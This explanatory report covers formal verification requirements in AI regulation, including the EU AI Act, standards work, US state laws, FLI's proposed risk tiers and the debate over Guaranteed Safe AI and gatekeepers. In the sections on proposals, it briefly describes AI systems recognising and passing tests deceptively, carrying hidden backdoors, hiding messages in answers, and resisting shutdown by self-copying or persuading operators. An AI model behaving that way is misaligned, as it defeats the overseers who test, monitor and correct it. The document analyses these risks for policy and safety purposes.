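# Formal verification requirements in AI regulation: what certification could establish for high-risk systems

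## What a formal proof is and what AI law now requires

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a formal model of a system satisfies a specification, usually with a computer checking the steps. The formal model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The specification is the full set of properties the system must have, where a property is a precise statement about behaviour that could be proved or refuted. Engineers have applied formal verification to conventional software for decades, but they began applying it to neural networks, the trained numerical functions behind most current AI, much more recently.

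AI regulation developed separately from formal verification. Legislators in Europe and several American states now require evidence about some AI systems, and some researchers would like that evidence to include a formal proof. How much such a requirement would achieve depends on what a proof establishes and how it affects a system's approval.

### A proof about a very small program

Consider a program that limits the doses of an infusion pump. It receives two whole numbers: g, the units of a drug that the patient has already had today, and r, the units that a nurse now requests. The daily limit is 50. The program sets the dose d by this rule:

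- if g + r ≤ 50, then d = r;
- otherwise, d = 50 − g.

The property to prove is g + d ≤ 50, meaning that the day's total never passes the limit.

A tester would run the program on a selection of inputs. With g = 10 and r = 20, the total is 30; with g = 45 and r = 20, it is 50. A thousand such tests establish the property for a thousand pairs of numbers, and the tester would have to judge whether it holds for the others.

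A proof works on the rule itself. The program has only two paths. On the first, d equals r, and the program has checked that g + r ≤ 50, so g + d ≤ 50. On the second, d equals 50 − g, so g + d is exactly 50. Every input takes one path or the other, so the property holds for all of them, including those nobody would think to try.

The argument rests on several assumptions. One is that the pump delivers exactly d. If g were already 60, the program would order a dose of −10 and the total would come to 50 on paper, but a pump cannot take a drug back out of a patient. So the proof is useful only if g starts between 0 and 50 and the record of g is correct.

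A less obvious assumption in the formal model is that whole numbers have no upper limit. Many processors store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a largest value of 2,147,483,647, and on many of them a sum beyond that value wraps round to a large negative number. If g = 1 and r = 2,147,483,647 on such a machine, the sum wraps to −2,147,483,648, which is less than 50, so the program delivers the request in full. Random testing would probably miss this fault, because for any given g at most 50 requests out of some two billion trigger it. The proof is still correct for the formal model, but that model differs from the deployed system, which consists of the code, hardware, configuration and users actually in service (and, for an AI system, the trained weights).

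The engineer can fix this by adding an assumption that no request exceeds 1,000 units, but then someone has to make sure that the keypad enforces it. Alternatively, the programmer can compare r with 50 − g instead of g + r with 50. That subtraction cannot overflow when g is between 0 and 50, so a new proof that uses 32-bit numbers in the formal model succeeds without the extra assumption.

Formal verification therefore proves only that a property holds if certain assumptions hold. A certificate that omits those assumptions overstates the result.

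A fast computer could run a program this small on every permitted pair of inputs within minutes, but for larger inputs the number of possibilities soon becomes too great. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, puts the number of possible colour images with n pixels at 256 to the power 3n. For an image of ten pixels by ten, that number has more than 700 digits. A guarantee over the whole input domain, the set of inputs that a claim covers, therefore requires reasoning about the inputs together instead of running them one at a time.

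### Soundness, completeness and proof checkers

A verifier is a program that takes a formal model and a property and searches for a proof. ISO/IEC list three possible results: a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property) or an inconclusive answer. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can always prove or disprove the property, given enough time.

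The dose limiter shows how a sound verifier can fail to decide whether a property holds. Suppose the verifier tracks only the range of each number. On the program's second path, g and d each lie between 0 and 50, so the range for their sum runs from 0 to 100. That range is too wide to show whether the sum stays below 50, so the verifier returns an inconclusive answer. The property is true, but the ranges don't capture the fact that d is small when g is large. The verifier is still sound, because the real total always lies inside the computed range, but it is incomplete.

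A regulator can tolerate incompleteness because it mainly burdens the company seeking approval, which must find a better tool or simplify its design. Unsoundness is much worse because it can lead to a false certificate, and verifiers are large programs with bugs of their own. A proof checker reduces that risk. It is a small program that confirms that each step of a finished proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Finding the proof may take weeks of computing, but the authority can rerun the check on its own computers, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that found it. The checker cannot establish whether 50 units was the right limit, which is a medical question, and it would accept a valid proof that used the wrong number.

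### Who checks, and what a pass allows

Certification grants permission based on evidence. To understand any scheme, one needs to know who sets the requirement, who supplies the evidence, who checks it and what the approval permits.

In the European Union, the legislature usually sets product requirements in general terms, and committees of engineers translate them into technical standards. The manufacturer, or "provider" in the case of an AI system, then gathers the evidence for a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the product meets the legal requirements. Depending on the product, the provider carries out the assessment alone or brings in a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the purpose. If the product passes, the provider can sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout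 the Union for its stated purpose. Market surveillance authorities can still investigate the product later and order its withdrawal.

The law or a standard could require a formal proof, or a provider could choose to offer one as evidence of compliance with a requirement that doesn't specify a method.

### High-risk systems and the postponed dates

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI systems mainly by their use and reserves its strict requirements for high-risk systems. A system can be classified as high-risk in either of two ways.

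Article 6(2) classifies the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives as examples software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, along with remote biometric identification and safety components in critical infrastructure. A provider can take one of these systems out of the high-risk class by documenting that it poses no significant risk. Article 6(1) covers an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws in Annex I, where that law requires an outside assessment. The Commission's example is robot-assisted surgery.

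The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk requirements when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. Part of the reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. In the second recital, the European Union (2026) attributed a heavier compliance burden than expected to the standards' "delayed preparation" and to slow national arrangements for conformity assessment.

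As of December 2026, the substantive requirements for high-risk systems do not yet bind anyone. Many existing systems will not be covered even after the new dates, because a system already on the market must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The amendment also changed which systems the requirements reach:

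- An AI component used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Machinery moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already held aircraft and cars. For Section B products only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly, and Articles 9 and 15 are not among them.
- For the products still in Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where requirements may give way to equivalent protection in the product's own law.

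Because machinery has been moved, amending Article 15 would not create a proof requirement for the AI in factory robots, and the requirement would have to go into the machinery rules.

### What Articles 9 and 15 demand

Article 9 requires providers to manage the risks of a high-risk system for as long as it is in use. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system before it reaches the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. The tests it requires produce measurements, such as an error rate below a threshold on suitable data.

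Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and resist outsiders' attempts to change its outputs, for instance with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. The terms "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" are too imprecise to prove or refute, so a provider would have to restate Article 15 as a formal property before attempting a proof.

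The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of either article. It did add a rule that a system covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the relevant conditions in that Act.

One element of the robustness duty looks well suited to proof. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), points to recital 75 of the Act, which mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. Such a mechanism can be ordinary software, similar to the dose limiter, and is then far easier to verify formally than the neural network it guards.

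Researchers who have tried to spell out what compliance involves have mostly proposed methods other than formal proof. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) broke the Act's requirements down into concrete checks. For Article 15, these are stress tests, detection of data drift, deliberate fault injection, backup components, red teaming (simulated attacks by a friendly team), handover to a human and calibration of confidence scores. They sort every check as either a "control", such as a documented procedure, or a "test", with no separate category for proofs. The scheme isn't an official reading of the Act, and they describe it as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, but it gives a fair idea of what a competent assessor might expect to find in the file. In writing about the AI Act, "verification" usually means any kind of check,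 so a clause that calls for "verification of robustness" does not call for formal verification.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Article 43 settles who checks. The answer varies with the route by which a system became high-risk.

| System | Who carries out the assessment | Articles 9 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
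| Annex III, all other uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A products (medical devices, lifts, toys) | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B products (aircraft, cars, machinery) | Whoever the product's own law names | No direct application |

Most Annex III systems thus need no outside approval. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants assesses its own work under Annex VI of the Act and keeps the documentation in case an authority asks for it. If the law required a formal proof from such a provider, the product might go on sale before any outsider saw the proof. A proof suits late inspection better than most evidence, because an authority can rerun a proof checker years afterwards and get the same answer, if the company has kept the proof, the formal model and the exact version of the system.

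The Act ties self-assessment of biometric systems to standards, and the amended Article 43 sets a similar condition for Section A products. Where a product law allows a manufacturer to skip outside assessment by following harmonised standards, it may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers therefore cannot use this option until those standards or specifications exist.

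The amendment also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for required third-party assessments when the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Notified bodies carry out these assessments on the Commission's behalf. AI systems in Annex I products are among the exceptions.

### The missing robustness standard

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards organisation drafts at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a page of questions and answers, explains that once the Commission has reviewed a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with the standard has a presumption of conformity. It is then up to the authorities to show that the system breaks the law. In its formal request to the standards organisations,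 the Commission limited this presumption to those requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that harmonised standards "are not mandatory" but would make compliance much easier (Euronews, 2025). Companies therefore have a strong incentive to follow them, because a company that doesn't is less certain that it complies and must persuade an assessor that its evidence is good enough. A robustness standard that accepted formal proof as one form of evidence, or required it for certain systems, would probably change behaviour more than a new recital in the Act.

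The standards are behind schedule. In a brief written soon after the Act's adoption, researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) attributed the delays to the difficulty of reaching consensus on what the standards should cover. CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations drafting them, adopted exceptional measures in October 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target.

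One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. It came out in July 2026, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission's decision referencing it appeared in the Official Journal that October. It changes very little for robustness, because it supports Article 17, which concerns how a company organises its work, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says, "This standard changes everything". The draft standard on risk management, the subject of Article 9, went out for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The cybersecurity standard reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its publication date.

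Work on a robustness standard has gone backwards. In December 2025 AESIA still expected the foundational text to be Part 2 of EN 18229, titled "Accuracy and Robustness". By July 2026 Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed Part 2 as transparency and showed no robustness part among the major standards in development. A page from DIN, the German standards institute, still pairs the old title with a summary about transparency, which explains some of the confusion between sources. Robustness now has its own project, Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for it gives a starting date of 4 August 2026 and shows no draft. DIN gives the same starting date for Part 4, on accuracy.

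This delay gives anyone who wants formal methods in European AI law an opportunity to influence the standard. The committee has sixteen months between the start of its project and the first application date, and the text is still unwritten. Defining robustness is a harder problem for the committee than choosing a method. *Lost in Vagueness* (November 2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of its performance should stay stable, which disturbances it must withstand and where it operates. It criticizes the planned standards for lacking this detail because they aim to cover every sector at once. Formal verification would make the omission obvious, since a verifier cannot start without a stated property and input domain.

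If the committee fails to deliver, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. These also carry a presumption of conformity, and a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission could use that power to ask for a proof for a narrow class of systems without going back to Parliament, though it has announced no such plan.

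### ISO/IEC 24029-2

In August 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. According to its introduction, statistical analysis can provide evidence that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

To verify a system formally, the user first defines it in a formal model that captures all its possible behaviours, then states the requirement mathematically, and finally applies a formal method to check whether the model meets the requirement. For example, the user can ask whether an image classifier that labels a picture "car" would change the label if someone altered the value of an arbitrary pixel. For a given network and picture, that question has a definite yes or no answer.

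The 2022 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, went into more detail, though its wording may differ from the final text. It distinguished local robustness from global robustness. Local robustness means that a network's decision stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one, such as every rotation of one car photograph by up to five degrees. A proof of this covers all those rotations, including fractions of a degree that no tester tried, but does not cover any other photograph. A global property holds over all possible inputs. Such properties are practical to write down when each input has a meaning, such as speed or distance in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and much harder to write down when the inputs are pixels.

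Stability is the extent to which an output stays the same while inputs vary. The draft also required a stability criterion to specify the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. The criterion must hold across that whole domain, so results on a training or validation dataset are not enough. These requirements could serve as the outline of a regulatory clause. But the standard is a methodology, so a drafter who relied on it would still have to decide how robust a given product must be. ISO/IEC also concede that formal methods can be hard to scale, but maintain that they apply to all types of neural network.

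The Spanish regulatory guide from AESIA adopts the same terms, including stability and sensitivity, and even the rotated car. For its worked example, a system that detects false reports, it recommends taking labelled reports, replacing 5 percent of the words at random, and checking that the classification stays the same. The guide calls this a local evaluation. It may be a good test, but it is far from a proof because it samples only a few of the possible variants. Replacing ten words in a 200-word report with words from a 10,000-word vocabulary gives more than 10^56 variants.

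ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not appear to be binding anywhere. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. Intertek Inform's retail page *ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (2023) shows Danish, British and Indian versions, but when a national standards body adopts a text, it only adds it to its catalogue. A project to adopt the standard at European level seems to have stalled, since Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* shows no stage later than January 2023. Even if the standard were adopted, following it would give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

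### The American state laws

The EU's high-risk rules apply to AI systems according to their use, so a small company's exam-scoring tool can fall under them. Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead apply according to who develops the model, and focus on large companies with the most capable models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require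 annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

These are duties to disclose, report and, in Illinois, submit to audit. They do not make a model's release depend on a certificate, so there is no approval process to which a proof requirement could be added. A proof requirement could arise indirectly in California, where a large developer can face penalties for failing to comply with its own published framework. If the developer voluntarily promised in that framework to prove some property of, say, its containment software, the promise would become enforceable.

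### Whether any AI law requires a proof

Neither the EU AI Act nor these state laws require a formal proof. The Act's high-risk requirements, once they apply, will call for testing and appropriate levels of robustness. The 2026 amendments don't add a proof requirement, and the first harmonised standard deals with company organisation.

The answer is less certain beyond those texts. South Korea and China have their own AI rules, which would need separate examination. So would sector-specific rules, especially in aviation, where regulators have dealt with formal methods for much longer. Defence and other public buyers can also require a proof by contract, even where no law does. The answer for Europe could change with the robustness standard.

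Article 11 of the Act requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. It does not prevent a provider from including a proof, along with the formal model and assumptions the proof depends on.

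## Proposals to make formal proof a condition of approval

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has made the most detailed proposal for compulsory proof. It published one version in 2023 and a revised one in February 2025. Neither is law in the European Union or the American states discussed above, but both come closer than any of those laws to the wording a drafter would need.

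### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The 2023 version had four levels, modelled on the "AI Safety Levels" of the AI company Anthropic. A system's level depended on what it could do and, for the top two levels, on the computing power used to train it, counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations). The second level called for safety audits. At the third, which began at 10^26 FLOP, national authorities would have to approve a numerical limit on the risk of major harm. The top level began at 10^27 FLOP and covered systems that might lead to AI capable of all economically valuable mental work. Their developers would have to submit a formal verification, and an international agency, the IAIA, would certify it.

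Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) has five risk tiers, RT0 to RT4. The first four depend on how many of three abilities a system has to a high degree:

- **Autonomy:** it carries out many-step tasks or complex actions in the world without significant human oversight.
- **Generality:** it has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody trained it for and can learn new ones.
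- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system does so across a broad range.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Qualitative guarantee: national authorities audit the system, including by simulated attack |
| RT2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with its national authority | Quantitative guarantee: national authorities approve the company's limit on the risk of major harm |
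| RT3 | Strong in all three | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | Formal guarantee: national authorities certify the company's formal verification |
| RT4 | Over 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned on the same terms |

In the 2023 version, a developer could exceed the threshold of 10^27 FLOP by supplying a proof, but under the 2025 version no proof would be enough. The certifier also changed, since an RT3 developer would have to satisfy the authorities of every country where people can use the system. A proof checker would help because each authority could use it to check the same proof.

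The RT3 proof must cover cybersecurity, controllability, a non-removable kill-switch and robustness to malicious use. The 2023 list also included "alignment with human values". FLI gave no reason for leaving it out, but nobody has a formal definition of human values that a verifier could use. A month later, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay published by FLI, analysed AI in terms of the same three abilities. The version of the tiers in its *Appendixes* keeps alignment on the RT3 list but requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of formal verification. A safety case suits alignment better because a developer can argue for alignment from evidence without a definition precise enough for a proof.

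FLI also wants proof that an RT3 system will never resist a shutdown. This requires much more than showing that the kill-switch hardware can cut the power. The proof would also have to cover everything the system might do beforehand, such as copying itself elsewhere or persuading the operator not to shut it down.

### RT3 and the agents of late 2026

In February 2025, FLI placed OpenAI's o3 model in RT2 because it was general and intelligent but not strongly autonomous. Current agents are strongly autonomous as well. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. The evaluator METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models can complete software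 tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. By FLI's definitions, such agents belong in RT3, or in RT4 if they exceed the computing limits.

A developer might try to get back into RT2 by making the user click "approve" before each purchase, then claiming that a human oversees the system. Aguirre anticipates this by defining autonomy to include systems that someone could easily make autonomous. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), a software engineer who maintains a widely used testing library, pointed out in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that only a trivial loop in the code separates a tool from an agent.

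If RT3 became law now, it would apply to products that people already pay for. No developer has a proof of the kind it describes, so it would act as a ban until someone produced one. FLI may accept that outcome, since it thinks nobody yet knows how to control such systems, but legislators should understand this effect before they vote.

### The case for requiring proof

The idea behind RT3 goes back to *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded FLI, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. They proposed that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, so that it provably satisfies requirements written by humans. They expected this to become feasible soon because AI would do the verification, and called this approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI".

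This is true by definition in one sense, because tests alone don't guarantee anything. But regulators approve drugs without a guarantee, so the case for compulsory proof also depends on the premise that testing cannot reduce the risk from these systems to an acceptable level.

Omohundro believes this because he expects powerful AI systems to search for every weakness and exploit it. Tests measure how often a system fails on ordinary inputs, but an attacker looks for the rare input that makes it fail. For instance, random testing would probably miss the infusion pump's overflow fault, but an attacker who could read the code would find it at once.

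*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the case at greater length. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper notes that OpenAI's testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. It adds that an insider could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect, and that a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but fewer than 0.4 percent collapsed per decade after engineers understood the theory. The comparison supports better theory more than proof, since engineers achieved that improvement without proving that any bridge would stand.

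Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of systems above some threshold of risk or capability to bear the burden of showing that they are safe. Their method has three components:

1. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
2. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
3. A **verifier** produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

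Suppose an AI model now chooses the doses for the infusion pump. According to the world model, each unit of the drug raises its level in the patient's blood by between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre. A sensor reads 30 and is accurate to within 2. Under the specification, the level must never exceed 60. For a dose of d units, the verifier calculates the worst case, 32 + 1.2d. It approves 23 units, which give at most 59.6, and rejects 24, which could give 60.8. This check doesn't depend on how the AI model arrived at either dose.

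This approach is broader than a demand for strict proof. The specification may limit the probability of harm instead of forbidding it, and the verifier may produce a full proof, a sound upper limit on that probability, or an estimate that approaches the correct limit with more computing time. FLI cites Dalrymple and colleagues for the quantitative guarantees in RT2, but cites Tegmark and Omohundro for RT3. It is therefore not enough for a drafter who wants RT3 to cite Dalrymple and colleagues.

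### Russell's limit on the risk of extinction

Russell (2023) argued for the same burden of proof in written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. He said that providers must show that their systems meet safety criteria before selling them, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it." He also conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival.

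By late 2025 Russell had proposed a numerical limit on the risk of extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if society accepts one chance in ten million per year of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. A podcast summary by Shortform (2025) gives the limit as less than one in 100 million per year. The nuclear comparison doesn't settle the figure, because FLI puts the American limit for meltdowns at one in a million per year, ten times the risk Russell starts from.

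Testing could not show that a system meets this limit. Even if the risk stayed constant, it would take about 300 million years without a failure to establish it with 95 percent confidence. The risk would have to be calculated from a world model, and the main uncertainty would then be whether that model is right. Suppose a proof shows that, according to the model, the annual risk is one in a billion, but there is one chance in 10,000 that the model omits something important and the annual risk is actually one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a hundred times Russell's limit, and a stronger proof would hardly change it. The limit is therefore useful for stating who must make the case for safety and how strong that case should be, but an authority could not measure a system against it.

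### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the fullest critique of these proposals and makes five objections. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and Omohundro added a long comment underneath.

**Formal proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world.** Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used PropCheck, a verification tool, on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed that the program was free of certain bugs, but not that every transistor would work or that the landing would succeed. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of the risk.

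Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that an inexact model can still support a guarantee if it is a "sound overapproximation". Such a model allows for everything the real system can do, and perhaps for some things it can't. The range of 0.8 to 1.2 in the pump example is meant to be an overapproximation of this kind. It makes the pump more cautious than necessary for some patients, since a patient at the bottom of both ranges could safely have had 40 units instead of 23.

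The danger is that the range may be too narrow. If a patient's kidneys are failing and each unit raises the level by 1.5, the approved 23 units could take it to 66.5. To address this, Ammann proposes a runtime monitor that compares readings with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative backup when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds objected in the comments that such monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitor checks whether they hold, but the objection does suggest that "guaranteed safe" is an unfortunate name.

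For the pump, Ammann's reply holds as long as doctors know the range well and give the drug slowly enough for the monitor to react. It would fail for a drug that did irreversible damage before the monitor's next reading.

**The threats that matter are too complex to model.** Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. The proof would require predicting what a new virus would do to a person, which would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells.

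Omohundro replies that under the proposal a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. The proof was never meant to establish which sequences are safe. This answers the objection for synthesisers, because software can easily check a sequence against a list. The board would then have to judge the biology, and a researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for its decision.

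Ammann defends a more ambitious approach, arguing that to show a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. Ammann admits that this is too hard at present and would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The check also covers only infection, so it would miss toxins that kill a cell by puncturing it from outside. This reply is a research plan that no regulator could rely on yet.

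There is almost no disagreement about chatbots. Dickson asks how anyone could model the effects of an answer that its reader might post online or put in a political speech. Ammann says that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety and that the approach is not promising for chatbots. This concession matters a great deal for RT3, because its general-purpose agents constantly read and write natural language.

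Dickson argues that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough, citing a Google project that spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann replies that a model which works with ranges needs only a range to start from, such as the pump's sensor reading of 30, give or take 2.

This is right for systems in which small errors stay small. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until the range of predicted outcomes includes almost everything, and the verifier has to reject every action. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

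Dickson argued that AI would not help until it was too late, because although it would become good at finding proofs, Dickson thought that writing the models and specifications was harder and that only a superintelligence would transform that work. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft models for people to check, and pointed out that scores on a theorem-proving benchmark had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year, but this was evidence of progress in finding proofs, which Dickson had already granted.

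For software, Dickson's timing now looks too pessimistic. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann cites an AI model that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit unaided, a job that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Verifying code against a precise specification doesn't require a model of the human body. But Ammann also writes, much as Dickson did, that as proving gets easier, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine carefully.

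An inspector can confirm that a proof is valid without knowing whether the circuits being inspected match the ones it describes. A person using a chatbot over the internet can check even less. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspection, and doubts that AI companies would agree to it.

Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to one exact version of a system, together with hardware that resists tampering. The cryptographic methods work well for software, because any change to a file changes its digital fingerprint. The problem remains for hardware, and Ammann listed it in 2026 among the open challenges. However, a regulator is better placed than Dickson's chatbot user, because the law can give it the right to inspect without the company's consent.

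### What the defenders would actually prove

Hatfield-Dodds raises a more basic objection than any of Dickson's. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and verification tools cannot handle anything near that size.

Of the two defenders, Ammann largely agrees with this and says the guarantees were never meant to be about large AI models themselves. Omohundro agrees about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Both would instead prove properties of the software between the AI model and the world. In Omohundro's version, the AI model may compute anything, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. A "gatekeeper" checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails.

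Under RT3, a gatekeeper could support proofs about a kill-switch and about the security of the software that contains the AI model. It could also support a proof of controllability if every action passes through it. It offers much less against malicious use, because a harmful request often looks legitimate, and the harm depends on what somebody does with the answer. If a system can talk to the people who would order a shutdown, a gatekeeper cannot show that the system will never resist one.

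A gatekeeper also limits the work an AI system can do. To stop the system from hiding messages in its answers, Ammann proposes accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the one correct answer. The system could then choose only whether to give that answer. This suits some mathematical problems, but very few jobs have a single correct answer. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. A legislature would also want to know this before making gatekeepers compulsory.

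### A proposal for artificial organs

Medical devices are much closer to the systems for which Ammann's replies succeed. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), propose formal verification for the software in artificial organs and similar devices, such as insulin pumps and artificial hearts. They fit proof into IEC 62304, the standard manufacturers already follow when they develop medical software, instead of asking for a new law. The results would go into the file a regulator already reads.

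Each stage of that standard gains something:

- **Planning:** the team writes down the properties to prove and keeps a register of the assumptions behind them.
- **Single units of code:** each unit gets a "contract" stating what it needs and what it promises, and a tool proves that the code keeps the promise for every permitted input. The ordinary tests stay.
- **Integration:** a tool explores every order in which the parts of a simplified design can interact, for instance when a backup controller takes over.
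- **The whole system:** the team checks alarm deadlines and safe operation against a model of the pump and the patient.
- **Release:** the manufacturer lists the properties that remain unproven, as well as the known defects.
- **Later changes:** the team redoes only the proofs that a change has broken.

In service, runtime monitors watch the assumptions that nobody could prove.

Two of the organisations behind the paper are Runtime Verification, a company that employs formal verification engineers, and Assurea, whose co-founders are among the authors. Some of its claims read like advertising, such as the claim that verification leaves "nothing to chance". The paper is more careful later, when it says the remaining gaps move to properties that nobody thought to state, assumptions about hardware and surroundings, and the argument that the model matches the software. A regulator could adopt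 the register of assumptions and the list of unproven properties straight away, even for manufacturers that prove very little.

The proposal is mainly about conventional control software. If a neural network chose the insulin dose, the same method would verify the limiter on its output, but the network itself would need other evidence.

### ARIA's change of aim

The largest test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, launched in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to use that success to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. A rule like RT3 would need roughly that political agreement.

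In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, published a second version of the thesis. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building verification tools. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, chiefly by using AI to produce verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity.

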